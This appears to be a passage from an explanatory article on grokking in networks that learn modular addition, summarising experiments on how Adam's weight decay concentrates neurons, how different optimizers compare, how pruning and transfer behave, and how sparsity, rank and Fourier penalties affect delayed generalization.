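The number of neurons changes because Adam makes coupled weight decay stronger for weights with small gradients. If the decay term is larger than the loss gradient, Adam still takes a full step, and the weight mostly shrinks. With λ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 0.1 has a decay term of 0.0001. If its loss gradient stayed at 0.00001, the weight would lose most of its size in about 100 steps.

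The imbalance also reinforces itself, because the gradient of a neuron's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights. In one control, Sager and colleagues kept the unequal gradient sizes but assigned them to different neurons at random at every step. The participation ratio rose to 0.99, so concentration requires the same neurons to keep receiving the small gradients.

Another experiment separated the gradient from the decay. For each neuron, s is the factor that makes its gradient as large as the average:

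| Gradient | Decay | Effective neurons | Nearly unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 155 | 84 |
| Multiplied by s | Unchanged | 254 | 0 |
| Unchanged | Divided by s | 254 | 0 |
| Multiplied by s | Multiplied by s | 147 | 92 |

Changing only the decay has the same effect as equalizing the gradients. If the decay and the gradients change by the same factor, the network stays concentrated, so concentration depends on the size of a neuron's gradient relative to its decay.

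With AdamW, whose weight decay is decoupled, the participation ratio was 0.91 without equalization and 0.96 with it. AdamW generalized within 20,000 epochs only with a weight decay of 1, the largest of the four values tested.

AdamW can still produce a concentrated network when gradients become smaller than Adam's ε. Adam then no longer enlarges them, so neurons with smaller gradients take smaller steps while decay continues. This happened in a transformer with 4,096 neurons and weight decay on all parameters, including those of layer normalization. Equalizing the gradients raised its participation ratio from 0.61 to 0.99, and dividing ε by s had almost the same effect. But when Sager and colleagues equalized the gradients and held their ratio to ε fixed, the participation ratio still rose to 0.82, so ε explains only about half of the change.

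In a transformer closely following the one Nanda and colleagues analyzed, the participation ratio was 0.96 both before and after equalization. The concentration at p = 31 is therefore not a general property of networks that learn modular addition.

A trainable multiplier on each neuron can concentrate the network into far fewer neurons. With weight decay on these multipliers, the first layer had only about 25 effective neurons out of 256. Layer normalization usually includes such multipliers, and adding it after the first layer had almost the same effect.

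### Comparing optimizers

Sager and colleagues next replaced Adam with eight other optimizers. They kept coupled weight decay in all of them except Nero, which has none and instead holds the norm of each neuron's incoming weights fixed. The table shows some of the results, with the delay measured from fitting the training pairs to 95% test accuracy:

| Optimizer | What it rescales | Effective neurons | Delay, epochs |
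|---|---|---|---|
| LARS | Each layer | 157 | 500–650 |
| Lion | Each weight, keeping only a sign | 137 | 650–700 |
| Adam | Each weight | 152 | 1,300–1,550 |
| Nero | Each neuron | 252 | 4,450–7,000 |
| Muon | Each matrix | 134 | 7,450–7,800 |
| Shampoo | Each matrix | 142 | 12,200–13,100 |

All the optimizers learned the Fourier algorithm. The delay varied about twentyfold, but most of the optimizers ran at only one learning rate, so the table can't be used to rank them by speed. The differences between Adam, Lion and Muon also don't test the margin theorems, because those theorems assume no weight decay and a shrinking learning rate.

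Nero rescales each neuron's gradient separately, so its large number of effective neurons fits the explanation. But Nero also differs from the others in having no weight decay, so the comparison alone can't show which difference matters. A controlled test returned to Adam and rescaled the gradients in groups of neurons, using one factor per group to equalize the groups' average gradients. Within a group, a neuron with half the gradient of its neighbor still had half after the rescaling. The participation ratio stayed near 0.6 with groups of eight, then rose to 0.70 with groups of four, 0.75 with pairs and 0.99 when each neuron had its own factor.

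Rescaling each neuron is not enough if it also rescales the decay. Adam-mini divides each neuron's gradient and coupled decay by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. Adam-mini's participation ratio was 0.59, the same as Adam's.

Some training methods, including sign-SGD and feedback alignment, fitted the training pairs but did not generalize within 15,000 epochs. Sign-SGD moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient. Feedback alignment replaces part of the gradient calculation with fixed random matrices. Sign-SGD takes the steepest step in the largest-weight norm, so matching an optimizer to a norm does not guarantee that it finds the Fourier algorithm.

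Sager and colleagues' explanation resembles Musat's account of weight decay after fitting. Weight decay normally shrinks the weights unopposed in directions that leave the training outputs unchanged, but a learning signal that is not a true gradient can keep counteracting it there. At the end of training, the weight norm in these directions was 5–9 in the methods that generalized and 26–135 in the others. This norm is less useful within one method, where no common early threshold predicted which runs would generalize.

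### Deletion, pruning and transfer

The number of neurons affects what happens when the network is damaged, compressed or retrained. At each step, greedy deletion removes the neuron whose absence lowers test accuracy most. The reference network fell below 50% accuracy after losing 23 neurons, and the network with equalized gradients did so after losing 61. When the experimenters instead forced a network's outgoing norms to be nearly equal, it was about as robust as the one with equalized gradients, so robustness seems to depend on the spread of the norms and not on how training produced it.

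Pruning removes the least useful neurons first, which favors the concentrated network. When the experimenters removed neurons in order of increasing outgoing norm, the concentrated reference network stayed above 90% accuracy until 62% of the layer was gone, while the equalized network could lose only 20%.

A network can need fewer neurons than its effective number suggests. With AdamW, the participation ratio was 0.93, yet careful pruning reduced the network to 77 neurons at 95% accuracy. With Adam and coupled decay, pruning left a similar number, 70, although the participation ratio was 0.59.

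For transfer, Sager and colleagues took networks that could add and trained them on another operation until test accuracy reached 90%:

| New operation | From concentrated network, epochs | From distributed network, epochs | From random weights, epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
| Multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |

Subtraction can use the same waves as addition, combined differently. The concentrated network learned subtraction more than twice as fast as the distributed one, partly because it had spare neurons. In a separate run, removing the nearly unused neurons before retraining raised the concentrated network's learning time from 652 to 1,204 epochs, about two thirds of the way to the distributed network's 1,480. Neither network had an advantage on a + b + 7, which requires changing only the output weights.

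### Penalties on sparsity and rank

Penalties other than L2 can also lead to delayed generalization. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained a ReLU network with embeddings on 40% of the pairs mod 97 and compared L2, L1 and nuclear norm penalties. The L1 norm favors weights of exactly zero. The nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values, favors low-rank matrices, which have few independent directions.

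The network generalized late with all three. A smaller penalty or learning rate lengthened the delay. With the L1 penalty and no weight decay, the L2 norm rose while the network generalized, as it did in the StableMax runs.

Notsawo and colleagues also prove that after gradient descent fits the data, it needs a number of further steps proportional to 1/(ηβ) to bring the penalty close to its minimum, where η is the learning rate and β is the penalty's strength. The result holds for a broad class of penalties if β is small and the loss is well behaved near the starting weights. It does not guarantee that a network with a small penalty will answer correctly on new data.

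As with misgrokking, that last step depends on the task. In one of their experiments, a linear model had to recover 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With an L1 penalty, it fitted the measurements early and recovered the numbers much later. With an L2 penalty, it reached the solution with the smallest L2 norm, which also fits the measurements but has too many nonzero numbers. When L2 training started from large weights, the error still changed abruptly, but the model never recovered the right numbers.

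For modular addition, the nuclear norm plausibly suits the Fourier algorithm because it favors low-rank matrices. Each frequency needs only a cosine and a sine, so an embedding with five frequencies can have rank 10, while an embedding that gives each of 97 numbers a linearly independent vector has rank 97. The ordinary L1 norm is less obviously suitable, because it favors zero entries and nearly every entry of a cosine is nonzero. The main results for these penalties cover accuracy and norms, which do not show whether the L1-trained network learned cosines, another periodic shape or something else.

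### Penalizing the frequencies directly

Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani, in *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, apply the L1 penalty after a Fourier transform. They penalize the strengths of the frequencies in the embedding and output weights, which favors using only a few. An example shows how much this changes the preference. Both vectors below have 97 entries and an L2 norm of 1, and the transform is scaled to preserve that norm:

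| Vector | Ordinary L1 norm | L1 norm of the frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1.0 | 9.8 |
| Cosine wave | 8.9 | 1.4 |

An ordinary L1 penalty is almost nine times as large for the cosine as for the one-hot vector, but an L1 penalty on the Fourier coefficients is only about one-seventh as large for the cosine as for the one-hot vector.

With this penalty, models trained up to three times faster and avoided the delay. The speedup suggests that ordinary training spends much of its time settling on a few frequencies. The speedup is weaker evidence about why ordinary training produces waves, because this penalty explicitly favors them.

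The choice of penalty builds on earlier work with recurrent networks, which read the two numbers one after the other. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that these networks also use only a few frequencies, and that the same frequencies appear in the embedding, the output weights and the hidden activity.

Dalal and colleagues also trained models on several operations at once. The models used the same set of frequencies for addition and subtraction. For addition and multiplication, they used different sets but mixed them in the same embedding dimensions, which made it harder to alter one operation without affecting the other. Applying the Fourier penalty to different groups of dimensions separated the two sets of frequencies.
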